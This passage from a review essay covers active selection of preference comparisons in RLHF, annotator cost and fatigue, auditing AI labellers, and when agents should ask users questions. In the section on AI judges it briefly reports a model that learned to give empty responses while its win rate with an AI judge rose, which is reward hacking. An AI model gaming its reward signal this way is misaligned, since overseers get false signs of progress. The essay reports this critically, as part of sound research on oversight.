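Here *C* depends on the model and the length of its responses. The formula sets an upper limit on how much a prompt can teach the model, so low-variance prompts can teach it little, but high variance doesn't guarantee a useful update. The limit is proportional to the cube root of the variance, so the variance has to fall to an eighth of its value to halve the limit.

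In one experiment by Guo and colleagues, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on all of UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of about 60,000 prompts with rated responses. A language model rated those responses, although Guo and colleagues describe the labels as human.

### Studies that reached different conclusions

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison of selection rules. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they collected responses from 30 language models. An ensemble of reward models estimated each response's quality, with a margin of error. A selection rule then picked two responses, and a large language model judged which was better. The ensemble learned from these judgments before the next batch.

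They proposed two rules that look for large gaps. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response would beat the other most decisively on the most optimistic plausible estimates. The other, DRTS, draws random scores from the plausible range, and pairs a response that scores highest in one draw with one that scores lowest in another. To test each rule, they trained the same model of eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) with DPO, and separately trained a new reward model. The table gives the improvement in average benchmark score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

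| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Gain with DPO | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Large gap (DRTS) | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Large gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Always a large model against a small one | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the large-gap rules gave better results than 60,000 random ones, which is the basis for the claim that these rules need one-sixth of the labels. Choosing the most uncertain pair did worse than choosing at random. For reward models, the uncertainty rule and random choice performed too similarly to tell apart, and the large-gap rules saved fewer labels, needing about 40,000 pairs to match the full original dataset.

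The last row of the table weakens the case for choosing questions carefully, because its rule gave the best DPO result of all without asking any questions. It pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and treats the first as better. However, most of its lead came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, and it did badly for reward models and with two alternatives to DPO.

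Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, came to a much less favourable conclusion. They trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with *online* DPO, which compares responses the model generates as it trains. Their selection rule first chose the prompts on which the model's responses were least predictable, then the pairs of responses with the largest gap in score. They measured success by how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's.

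In the 27 reported combinations of model, task and judge, random pairs had the higher average in 17 and selected pairs in 10, though many of the differences were well within the noise. When the judges were models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, random pairs had the higher average in all six combinations. In two of those six, the model trained on selected pairs beat its own starting version slightly less than half the time. Each cycle of choosing and training took 181 seconds with selected pairs and 9 seconds with random pairs.

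Selection did seem to protect some models from collapse. In a few runs, training ruined a model's general abilities, as shown by a plunge in accuracy on standard tests. Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations with random pairs and in three with selected pairs. Oh and colleagues ran each combination only three times, so one bad run could produce such an average. In one combination, the model collapsed only with selection.

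In a third study, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) found that choosing questions carefully greatly reduced the number of labels needed to train a nine-billion-parameter model at Google DeepMind. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and an ensemble of 100 small networks predicted which response in each pair would be preferred. The system then asked about the pair on which those predictions varied most. When a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the top-ranked pair was "positive" and "Neutral." and the lowest-ranked was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which differ only in wording. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the system matched one trained on 200,000 labels for a fixed set of responses. The researchers expect a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, but they got that figure by extending their curves well beyond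 the data.

Outside language models, the gains from selection look small. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to balance several teachers' preferences. They compared asking about random pairs of clips with asking about the pairs for which their reward models' predictions were most uncertain. Choosing the uncertain pairs gave a modest gain. Lengthening the clips from one step to 50 made a bigger difference with the same 300 questions per teacher, and they concluded that the amount of behaviour a question covers matters more than which behaviour it shows.

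| | Melikidze and colleagues | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues | Adikari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | Language model, 8 billion parameters | Language model, 9 billion | Four language models, 1.7 to 7 billion | Simulated running robot |
| Candidates | Responses from 30 models | 16 responses from the model in training | Responses from the model in training | Recorded clips of the robot |
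| Rule | Large predicted gap | Most varied predictions | Unpredictable prompts, then large gap | Most uncertain prediction |
| Who answered | A language model | A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Reward models and GPT-5 models | Scripted teachers |
| Main comparison | Random pairs and fixed datasets | Training on a fixed set of responses | Random pairs from the same model | Random pairs |
| Labels | 5,000–10,000 against 60,000 | Under 20,000 against 200,000 | Equal numbers | Equal numbers |
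| Result | Better with one-sixth of the labels or fewer | Equal with one-tenth | No consistent gain | Modest gain |

### Why the results differ

Oh and colleagues suggest that their candidates differed little. A modern model's own responses are all fairly good and relevant to what it needs to learn, so even a random pair is useful. Melikidze and colleagues used responses from 30 models of very different sizes, so a rule that looks for large gaps between responses could find many. This probably explains part of the difference in results, but it can't explain all of it, because Asghari and colleagues also used only the model's own responses.

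The choice of baseline explains more of the difference. Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold saving against training on a fixed set of responses. Unlike that baseline, their system updated the model after every 64 labels, used a small adjustment that stopped performance from crashing, and chose its questions. A version that updated continuously but asked about random pairs also did much better than the fixed set, so selection accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. Christiano and colleagues had found in 2017 that comparisons collected during training were more useful than comparisons collected beforehand. Oh and colleagues' random baseline already had this advantage, which left less for selection to add.

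However, Melikidze and colleagues drew their random pairs from the same pool as their selected ones, and the large-gap rules still performed clearly better. More than half of DRTS's lead over random pairs came from AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares responses, but DRTS also led on the tests of mathematics, instruction-following and truthfulness.

The scores that the rules relied on differed as well. Melikidze and colleagues estimated gaps with an ensemble that learned from every batch of labels. Oh and colleagues used the score implied by DPO itself, which measures how far training has moved the model towards a response:

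implied score = β · log(probability now / probability at the start)

β is a constant. At the first step, the model has not moved, so every response scores zero and the rule has nothing to go on. Later, a large gap means that the model already favours one response strongly. If the judge agrees, DPO makes only a small update, because its updates shrink as the model's preference for the right response grows. The rule may therefore have spent many of its questions confirming what the model had already learned. Oh and colleagues tested only this rule and did not check this explanation, but it would mean that their result counts against one kind of selection more than against selection in general.

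Whether it is better to ask about near-ties or large gaps may also depend on how the system uses the answers. In DPO, the model trains directly on the pairs that people judge, so each pair has to be both informative to ask about and clear enough to learn from. The most uncertain pairs are not clear enough. Asghari and colleagues used different pairs for the two purposes. Their system asked about uncertain pairs to improve the reward model, then used that model to find the best and worst of the 16 responses and trained the language model mainly on these clearer pairs.

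### What the AI judges leave out

In all four main experiments, a program or another model answered the comparisons instead of a person, which makes large tests affordable. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) also uses a simulated annotator. It reports more accurate reward models from small numbers of questions and leaves tests with human raters to future work.

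Some of these stand-ins were poor judges. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, a two-billion-parameter model learned to write shorter and shorter responses until it produced nothing for any of the 16 prompts they checked, while its win rate with the judge rose above 70%. A person comparing an empty reply with a real one would have stopped this early. When the labels are this bad, comparing selection rules mainly shows which rule leads the model to exploit the judge's mistakes faster.

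A good AI judge takes about as long to compare a hard pair as an easy one, but people may slow down, guess, or give up on close calls. Selecting pairs by uncertainty gives them more of these. Christiano and colleagues saw signs of this on Atari, where real feedback was often only as good as simulated feedback with 40% fewer labels. With human labels, their agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. People could take longer to label 20,000 uncertain pairs than 30,000 random ones, yet a study that counts only labels would report a saving of a third.

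The same problem affects the result about clip length. Adikari and colleagues held the number of questions fixed, so a 50-step clip counted the same as a single step, although it takes longer to watch. Christiano and colleagues had also found that longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. Viewers needed some time to understand even a short clip, and beyond that, viewing time grew in proportion to clip length. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered people's time rather than just the number of questions, and chose the shortest clip length at which the initial effort no longer dominated.

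### Whether selection pays

Only Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of the labellers' time. They calculated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of computing cost about $25. Halving the number of labels would have cut the total from $61 to $43. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would soon make little difference.

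Adikari and colleagues reported how long annotation took but not what it cost. In their small trial with people, two of the researchers each answered 200 questions in under half an hour. Oh and colleagues measured computing time but not annotation time, and the others counted labels. Melikidze and colleagues acknowledge that their method saves annotation but not computing, since it generates 30 responses to every prompt and asks about two. In their 2007 work on voicemail, Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu subtracted the cost of a question from its benefit. None of the selection rules in these experiments does this, so none provides a way to tell when the next question isn't worth asking.

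Whether the twentyfold slowdown matters depends on the price of a label. Selection added 172 seconds of computing to each of Oh and colleagues' cycles, which comes to about 14 cents if the processor costs $3 an hour. At Christiano and colleagues' rate of 0.7 cents a label, selection would have to save about 20 labels per cycle to pay for itself, so random choice is the sensible default. If each label is a $5 judgment from a doctor, selection has to save only one label every 35 cycles.

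## How much human attention does training from feedback need, and where is it best spent?

The price of a label depends on whose attention it uses. A paid annotator has sat down to label, so a question does not pull them away from anything. Their employer pays for the time, and their answers may get worse as they tire. If Ana's phone asks her to compare two draft replies while she is working, she loses the time she spends answering and also bears the expected cost of interruption (ECI):

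cost of a user's label = value of the time spent answering + ECI

If her time is worth $30 an hour and the comparison takes a minute, answering costs her $0.50. The expected cost of interruption (ECI) adds $0.70, for a total of $1.20. If the phone waits until she is free, the label costs her only $0.50.

Much of the research on interruptions applies to users but not to annotators, because resumption lag and waiting for a break between steps matter only when someone has a task to return to. In Mark, Gudith and Klocke's experiment, interrupted people worked faster but felt more stress. This finding probably applies to annotators too, so an employer who watches only their speed may not notice the strain.

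Some people belong to both groups. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLTHF* that privacy rules may let only a company's own specialists see its data. Those specialists have other work, so the company both pays for their time and interrupts them.

### How many judgments, and how long they take

Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 comparisons for each Atari game, and language-model projects soon used far more. OpenAI's 2020 TL;DR dataset has 93,000 training comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Anthropic's 2022 HH-RLHF dataset, about helpful and harmless chat, has 161,000.

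Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) described a newer project in unusual detail in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million existing comparisons, nearly all of which contained text by language models, and trained reward models on 26 million of them. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. At that rate they would have labelled roughly 80,000 to 120,000 comparisons, or one in 330 to 500 of those gathered. Each label took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

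Other developers explain their annotation choices less fully. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) found that projects choose, instruct and check their annotators in very different ways, and that their technical reports often give only some of the reasons or none.

How long a judgment takes depends largely on how much the person has to look at or read. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a very small study, people took 10.7 seconds per item to compare paintings and 27.3 seconds to rate them. The 21 evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) took just under a minute on average to judge a chatbot conversation, not counting long pauses. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), choosing between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question took 419 seconds (about seven minutes).

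These differences change a labelling budget enormously. For 50,000 comparisons, the hours are:

| Time per comparison | People label all 50,000 | People label 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 seconds | 149 | 9 |
| 1 minute | 833 | 50 |
| 419 seconds | 5,819 | 349 |

At one minute per comparison, one person working full time would need about 21 weeks to label everything, or 50 hours (just over a week) to label 6%. This assumes that the 6% are no harder than the rest. If a model handles the easy comparisons and the remaining 6% take three minutes each, the person would need 150 hours.

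Someone who has read two long answers can give more than a single preference. In the study of text spans, annotators who also marked the phrases they liked and disliked took 455 seconds, only 9% longer. They produced an average of 10.4 training pairs instead of one, although pairs made from the same two answers can't be worth as much as ten separate comparisons. Spoken explanations added far more time. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, recording people's reasons afterwards raised the total to about six minutes per item.

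### When annotators tire

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two students also gave longer and longer runs of the same label, which suggests they had stopped thinking about each tweet.

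The student annotators sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under nine, but most of that speedup came before agreement dropped. Agreement fell most sharply in a batch that coincided with the end of a university quarter, when assignments were due.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students had labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. The software hid their answers from one another, but students who labelled a tweet in the same minute may have been sitting together, and some of their agreement could have come from talking. Later batches were also more spread out in time, which makes the effect of fatigue hard to separate from that of timing. An employer could check for fatigue more directly by mixing in items that the same annotators had labelled weeks earlier.

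### People or models on the same budget

A language model doesn't tire, and its labels are much cheaper. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, priced a human-labelled comparison at $1.30, based on what an earlier project had paid crowdworkers. A comparison written and judged by models cost one to two cents. At these prices, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or more than 50,000 synthetic ones.

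They trained three models of seven to eight billion parameters on each kind of data. With synthetic data, most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars, then levelled off. Human data did little at those budgets. At $13,000, which bought 10,000 comparisons, it overtook the best synthetic result for helpfulness in two of the three models, but it never caught up for summaries. A language model judged the results and could have favoured data written by language models, though its verdicts matched those of two researchers about as often as the two researchers' verdicts matched each other.

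On average, splitting $13,000 between the two sources did no better than using the better source alone. But Banerjee and colleagues only combined two separate datasets, and did not have people correct the model's labels.

### Sending people only the likely mistakes

Xu and colleagues did use people that way. In their method, reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback (RLTHF), a language model first labels every comparison. The system trains a reward model on those labels and calculates for each pair:

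margin = score of the chosen response − score of the rejected response

The reward model learns the patterns that most of the labels share. A label with a large positive margin fits those patterns and is probably right, while one with a large negative margin contradicts them and is probably wrong.

The method ranks the pairs by margin and looks for the bends in the resulting curve. Suppose the upper bend is at a margin of 2. The system keeps the labels above 2 and reverses those below −2 without asking anyone. People review pairs from −2 upwards. The system then trains a new reward model on the more reliable AI labels and the human corrections, repeating each correction four times so that the far more numerous AI labels do not outweigh it. It ranks the pairs again and sends people the next batch. Each round takes about 1% of the full dataset.

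| | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Share labelled by people | 6% (about 9,700) | 7% (about 6,500) |
| Accuracy with GPT-4o's labels | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy after RLTHF | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Win rate: AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate: people label a random share of the same size | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Win rate: RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate: people label everything | 55.7% | 60.2% |

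The win rates measure how often a judge preferred the trained model to its starting version. Human labels on randomly chosen examples barely improved on the AI labels, so the benefit came from choosing which examples people checked and from how the system used their corrections. Without the repetition and the exclusion of doubtful labels, accuracy hardly rose.

However, Xu and colleagues collected no new human labels for this experiment. For the "human" answers, they used the labels already in the datasets, after reversing every one that contradicted the predictions of a reward model trained on the originals (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR). They had some reason to do this, since models trained on the altered labels did better. But labels that already fit one reward model are easier for another to learn. Real annotators would also have had to label thousands of the hardest pairs in a row.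 The 6% figure is therefore better evidence that a model's mistakes cluster among the pairs the method selects than that a company could cut its labelling hours by 94%.

The Skywork project used a different method to get more from each human label. After each round, the system tested its reward model on pairs that people had labelled. For every pair the model got wrong, the system fetched up to eight similar unlabelled pairs. If the model was right and gave its answer a probability *p*, the system fetched 8 × (1 − *p*) pairs, rounded up, so a probability of 0.6 brought in four and 0.95 brought in one. Language models then labelled the new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. In a test on one round, checking by language models without human examples raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and adding the examples raised it by another 0.9. Human checking raised it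 by 2.3 points over the starting model.

Annotators' labels were much more useful when the annotators had more help. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the score by 0.4 points. With notes on what to look for, the gain was 1.1 points, and with search engines and AI tools as well, it was 3.2. Careful labels take longer, but if gains simply add up, they would have to take eight times as long as quick ones before the two gave the same gain per hour.

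A program can also learn to route each comparison to a person or a model. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that the selection rule should also choose which person or which model. As with deferring to an expert, the person's greater accuracy has to be worth the extra price.

Liu and colleagues measured how often each matched their final verified labels. On objective questions, language models alone matched 75% and people without AI tools 81%. On subjective ones the figures were 63% and 76%. If a person costs $1.29 more per label, a wrong label must do about $21 of harm to justify a person for an objective question but only about $10 for a subjective one. (People using AI tools had produced the verified labels, so this comparison may understate both.)

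*MM-RLHF* (2025) likewise found GPT-4o significantly worse than human experts at comparing responses in tasks that combine text with other media, and recommended having people judge ambiguous questions and close comparisons. Newer models have overtaken GPT-4o, so a router needs new measurements whenever the AI labeller changes.

A system can collect feedback from both people and AI judges. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) sets a separate budget for each and accounts for the AI judges' biases when choosing comparisons. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, this method predicted human choices slightly better than using human labels alone. Its advantage over a rival selection rule shrank as the number of AI judgments grew.

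### Which person to ask

Annotators differ too, and the same person may be good at judging legal answers and poor at mathematical ones. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the comparison and the annotator together. They give each annotator a reliability, β, for each subject:

P(annotator prefers the better response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · gap))

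If the gap in quality between the two responses is 1, an annotator with a β of 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, and one with a β of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. The more reliable annotator's answer then carries about seven times as much statistical information.

In this model, a less reliable annotator can be more informative than a reliable one on easy comparisons. If the gap is 3, the reliable annotator will almost certainly choose the better response, so their answer adds little. The less reliable one is right 82% of the time, and how often they make mistakes gives some indication of the size of the gap, so their answer carries nearly four times as much information. A company following this rule would save its experts for close comparisons. But this advice assumes people make mistakes only when responses are similar, and a bored annotator may also click at random on easy pairs.

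The system also has to estimate each β. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) warns that a system with poor estimates may overlook its best annotator. Asking several people about the same items early on gives better estimates, but uses more of their time.

An annotator with a low β may also be consistent but want something different from the other annotators. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the statistical review, discusses whether a reward model should represent average preferences, those of a subgroup or those of one person. A system that sends fewer questions to people who disagree with the majority is already built around average preferences, perhaps without anyone having decided that it should be.

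### Buying answers that can be checked

Some questions, such as mathematics problems, have a correct answer, but finding it may still take an expert's time. A model can be trained without the expert by having it answer each problem several times and treating the most common answer as correct. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, found that this worked at first and then collapsed. When the majority was wrong, training rewarded the mistake, which made the next majority more likely to be wrong.

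Wang and colleagues asked which problems are most worth having a person solve, and measured how far knowing the right answer would change the training signal. Suppose the model answers "12" five times and "15" three times, and training treats the most common answer as correct. If the right answer is 12, learning it changes nothing. If it is 15, training would have rewarded five wrong answers and penalised three right ones. If it is 20, none of the eight answers deserved a reward. The training signal changes twice as much when the answer is 15 as when it is 20, so the problems most worth having solved are those the model sometimes solves but usually gets wrong.

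Since nobody knows the right answer beforehand, their system, CARE, predicts the change. It keeps the majority answers that look reliable, buys answers where it expects the largest change, and drops the remaining problems. These are average scores on six mathematics tests:

| Model size (parameters) | No answers bought | Random 20% | CARE's 20% | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
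| 4 billion | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| 8 billion | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

Selection accounts for only part of the difference between the two middle columns. The random version kept training on the majority's answers to the other 80% of problems, including the wrong ones, whereas CARE dropped many of those. When Wang and colleagues trained the random version only on the answers it had requested, it improved. A developer with a small budget may gain a good deal just by discarding doubtful labels, which takes no human time.

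### When the model is confidently wrong

These methods send people to the cases where a model seems likely to be wrong. Suppose the AI labeller consistently rates confident answers about medicine above correct ones. The reward model learns that preference, the bad labels get large positive margins, and RLTHF keeps them. Xu and colleagues had people check some labels in this high-margin region, but the check covered less than 0.1% of the data, which would be fewer than 50 pairs in the 50,000-comparison budget. If 1% of the kept labels were wrong, a random check of 50 would find no mistakes about 60% of the time.

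A second AI judge may not help, because two judges that share a bias will agree with each other. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) warns that judges with different prompts or models can in effect be copies, adding nothing once the others have answered.

Random audits by people are a more dependable safeguard. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) describes a labelling policy that gives every comparison at least a small chance of going to a person, however predictable the answer seems. Suppose people label 3,000 of the 50,000 comparisons because the model's predictions are uncertain, and the system also sends them a random 1% of the other 47,000. The extra 470 judgments add about eight hours to the original 50 hours. If 5% of the trusted labels are wrong, the audit will usually estimate the error rate to within two percentage points. If 1% are wrong, the chance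 that the audit finds no errors is below one in a hundred.

The chance of auditing a label should rise with the harm a mistake would do, because a uniform random audit can miss rare but serious mistakes. If the bad labels are all among 47 questions about drug doses, a random 1% audit will include none of those questions about 62% of the time. A person could check all 47 in under an hour.

Auditors also have to agree on what counts as a mistake. When two members of Banerjee's team judged the same 50 comparisons for each task, they agreed on 80% for helpfulness and only 60% for summaries. One person auditing summaries would therefore count many differences of opinion as errors. Having a second person check only the labels the first disputed would remove some of these without doubling the work.

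### Feedback from people using a product

A company can avoid paying annotators by learning from its users. Some products show two responses and ask which is better, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) is about learning from this kind of comparison. This doesn't save any attention. If 50,000 users each spend a minute on one comparison, they spend the same 833 hours as annotators would, and some of them are also interrupted in what they were doing. Users do have one advantage over annotators, because they know what they wanted.

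Optional ratings are less of a burden, but the people who give them are not typical. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 1% of them click "thumbs up", while 10% of the 100 dissatisfied users click "thumbs down". The company receives nine good ratings and ten bad ones for a product that 90% of its users like. Having more users would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

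Edits take no extra attention, because people make them for their own purposes. If Ana changes "Call you at six" to "Sorry I missed you, I'll call at six", the phone can record that she prefers the second version. But if she sends a poor draft unchanged because she is in a hurry, the phone may count that as approval. Its drafts would then appear to be best on her busiest days. Other in-stream supervision has the same weakness.

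Banerjee and colleagues tested one large source of such feedback, 385,000 comparisons inferred from Reddit votes. A comment counts as better if it scored higher than an earlier comment on the same post. Training on these comparisons made models from all three families less helpful, while comparisons by annotators with explicit guidelines kept improving results as the budget grew. The researchers point out that comments also gain votes for being funny, being visible and fitting in with a community. Restricting the topics and filtering by score did not solve the problem.

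That result is more a reason to be cautious about votes than a measurement of product feedback. Forum comments are written differently from an assistant's replies, and this difference may have hurt the models regardless of the votes. The voters also usually hadn't asked the question themselves. A fairer test would train separate models on ratings, edits and paid comparisons of the same assistant's responses.

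Random questions, like those BusyBody used to test its models, can show how misleading implicit feedback is. If a company asked 400 randomly chosen users, at a break between tasks, whether a response had helped, it could estimate the share of satisfied users to within about five percentage points. At a minute each, this would take less than seven hours in total. The estimate is reliable only if most of them answer, because the busy users who dismiss the question may be the same ones who send drafts without editing them.

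## When should an AI agent stop work to ask its user a question?

A company that wants to know whether a response helped can wait to ask until the user is between tasks. An agent halfway through a job often can't wait, because somebody may have to undo each step it takes on a wrong assumption. But people hand work to an agent so they can do something else. A question interrupts them, and the job may stop until they reply.

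### Estimating the value of a question with a language model

LookOut had one goal to estimate and six utilities to look up. Ana can ask a modern agent for almost anything, in her own words, and no classifier trained on a thousand emails could cover that. In *Value of Information*, Dong and colleagues used a language model to supply the estimates. Their agent starts with a list of things the user might mean and a few possible questions, each with a fixed set of answers. It then goes through four steps:

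1. The model gives each possible meaning a probability.
2. For each question, it predicts how the user would reply under each meaning.
3. It adds each possible reply to the conversation and estimates the probabilities again.
4. From these estimates it calculates the question's net value, using a fixed charge for asking.

The agent asks the best question if its net value is positive, and starts again after each real reply.

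Suppose Ana writes, "Book me a flight to London for Thursday's meeting." The agent estimates a 0.6 probability that she wants to fly on Thursday morning and a 0.4 probability that she wants to arrive the night before. The right flight is worth 10 points to her and the wrong one 4. Booking the morning flight immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. If Ana's reply would reveal which flight she wants, asking raises the expected value to 10, so the question is worth 2.4 points. If answering takes attention worth 1 point to her, the agent should ask.

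Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks:

- identifying one of 100 animals, for 1 point
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases from a real conversation between a doctor and a patient, for 10 points
- predicting which of three flights a traveller would choose, given five earlier choices
- buying a product in a simulated online shop after the researchers had removed details from the request

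The main competing methods either asked a fixed number of questions or kept asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The researchers tuned these methods separately for each task and charge. Their own method needed no tuning and matched or beat the best competing method in 18 of 20 conditions.

It did worse when questions were expensive. These are Gemini's scores on the animal and disease tasks combined:

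| Charge per question | Best tuned rival | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 (never asks) | −0.96 |

The last row is odd, because an agent that valued its questions correctly should do at least as well on average as one that never asks. Unless the difference is due to chance, the model overestimated how much the answers would help. Its probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals, and the diseases were worth ten times as many points.

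The researchers chose the utilities and the penalty for asking a question themselves, and the answers came from simulated users. The penalty was the same for the tenth question as for the first, although people lose patience when the same voice assistant keeps asking them questions. The researchers also fixed the possible questions in advance, so the experiment tested whether an agent can tell when to ask, but not whether it can think of a good question.

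### When the user can correct the result

So far, the agent's choice of flight has been final. If it only reserves a seat and shows Ana the itinerary, she can send it back. Suppose that doing so takes *x* points of her effort and always gets her the right flight. Acting first is then worth 10 − 0.4*x*, and asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9. In general, if both routes end at the right result, the agent should ask when:

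cost of the question < probability of a wrong guess × cost of correcting it

In this example, going ahead and asking are equally good when a correction takes 2.5 points. If fixing the itinerary takes Ana 2 points, the agent should go ahead, with an expected value of 9.2 points. If the ticket is non-refundable and she can't correct the mistake, going ahead has an expected value of 7.6 points, so the agent should ask.

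REVOIR, a method Nguyen-Hien and colleagues proposed in September 2026, uses a language model to make this comparison. It simulates the user's reply to a question and the user's correction of a finished answer, then chooses the option with the higher expected value. It penalizes words rather than questions. Messages within a set length carry no penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows with length.

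The first test of REVOIR used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 questions that each have several reasonable readings. In one version, where the agent's first answer was final, REVOIR answered more accurately than a standard agent that reasons before it acts. Choosing questions by information gain did about as well as REVOIR or slightly better, but with GPT-5.4 mini, the methods based on uncertainty asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

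In the other version, a simulated user could correct the answer. When the researchers ran both versions with a small Llama model, REVOIR was the only method whose combined number of questions and corrections fell once corrections were possible. The other methods led to more of both.

In the second test, ADAPT, the agent cooked in a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects for users with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of its users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions in this kitchen, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Without the examples, it satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an agent that always asked, with one-eleventh as many questions. However, the designers of the other agents had not penalised questions, so those agents had no incentive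 to ask fewer.

Correction works only if the user notices the mistake. Suppose Ana spots a wrong flight in the itinerary only half the time. Acting first is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4) = 8.4 points, less than the 9 from asking, even though a correction still subtracts only 2 points. The simulated user in the main experiment checked every answer against its goal. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that REVOIR also worked with an inattentive simulated user, but they have not tried it with real people. An agent that relies on corrections should make its assumptions easy to spot, for example by putting "morning flight, returning Friday" at the top of the itinerary.

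### How quickly an answer loses its value

REVOIR asked all its kitchen questions before it started cooking. In longer jobs, an agent can ask at any point, and Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much the timing matters. They began with a simple model. Let C(*t*) be the share of the agent's actions up to time *t* that depend on the missing information. If the agent can't undo those actions, then:

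value of an answer at time *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(*t*))

If 75% of the agent's work so far depends on a misunderstood goal, an answer is worth at most a quarter of what it was worth at the start. They predicted that C would rise quickly when the goal was missing, because the goal shapes almost every step, and more slowly when an input was missing, such as which file to use.

The team took 84 tasks from *LHAW* (2026), a method for removing selected details from existing tests of agents. They ran each task three times under each of seven conditions. The agent received full instructions, or never got the missing detail, or received it in a message 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. They measured progress against the number of actions the same model needed when it had full instructions. With three or four models per test, this came to over 6,000 runs. A task counted as a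 success if at least one of the three attempts worked:

| Test and missing detail | Never told | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
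| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The clearest result comes from MCP-Atlas, where agents use a series of software tools. Learning the goal 10% of the way through a task almost doubled the success rate, but learning it at 70% gave no benefit. The tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" meant the first or second action. The figures come from only 18 task-model pairs, of which 14 succeeded when the agent learned the goal at 10% and seven when it learned the goal at 70%.

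Gulati and colleagues concluded that information about inputs keeps its value until about halfway through the task. Its value did fall more gradually on MCP-Atlas, but it also started lower. By the 30% point, the gain from learning about inputs, compared with never being told, had already fallen to 0.03 (about one pairing in 28), while the gain from learning the goal was still 0.10.

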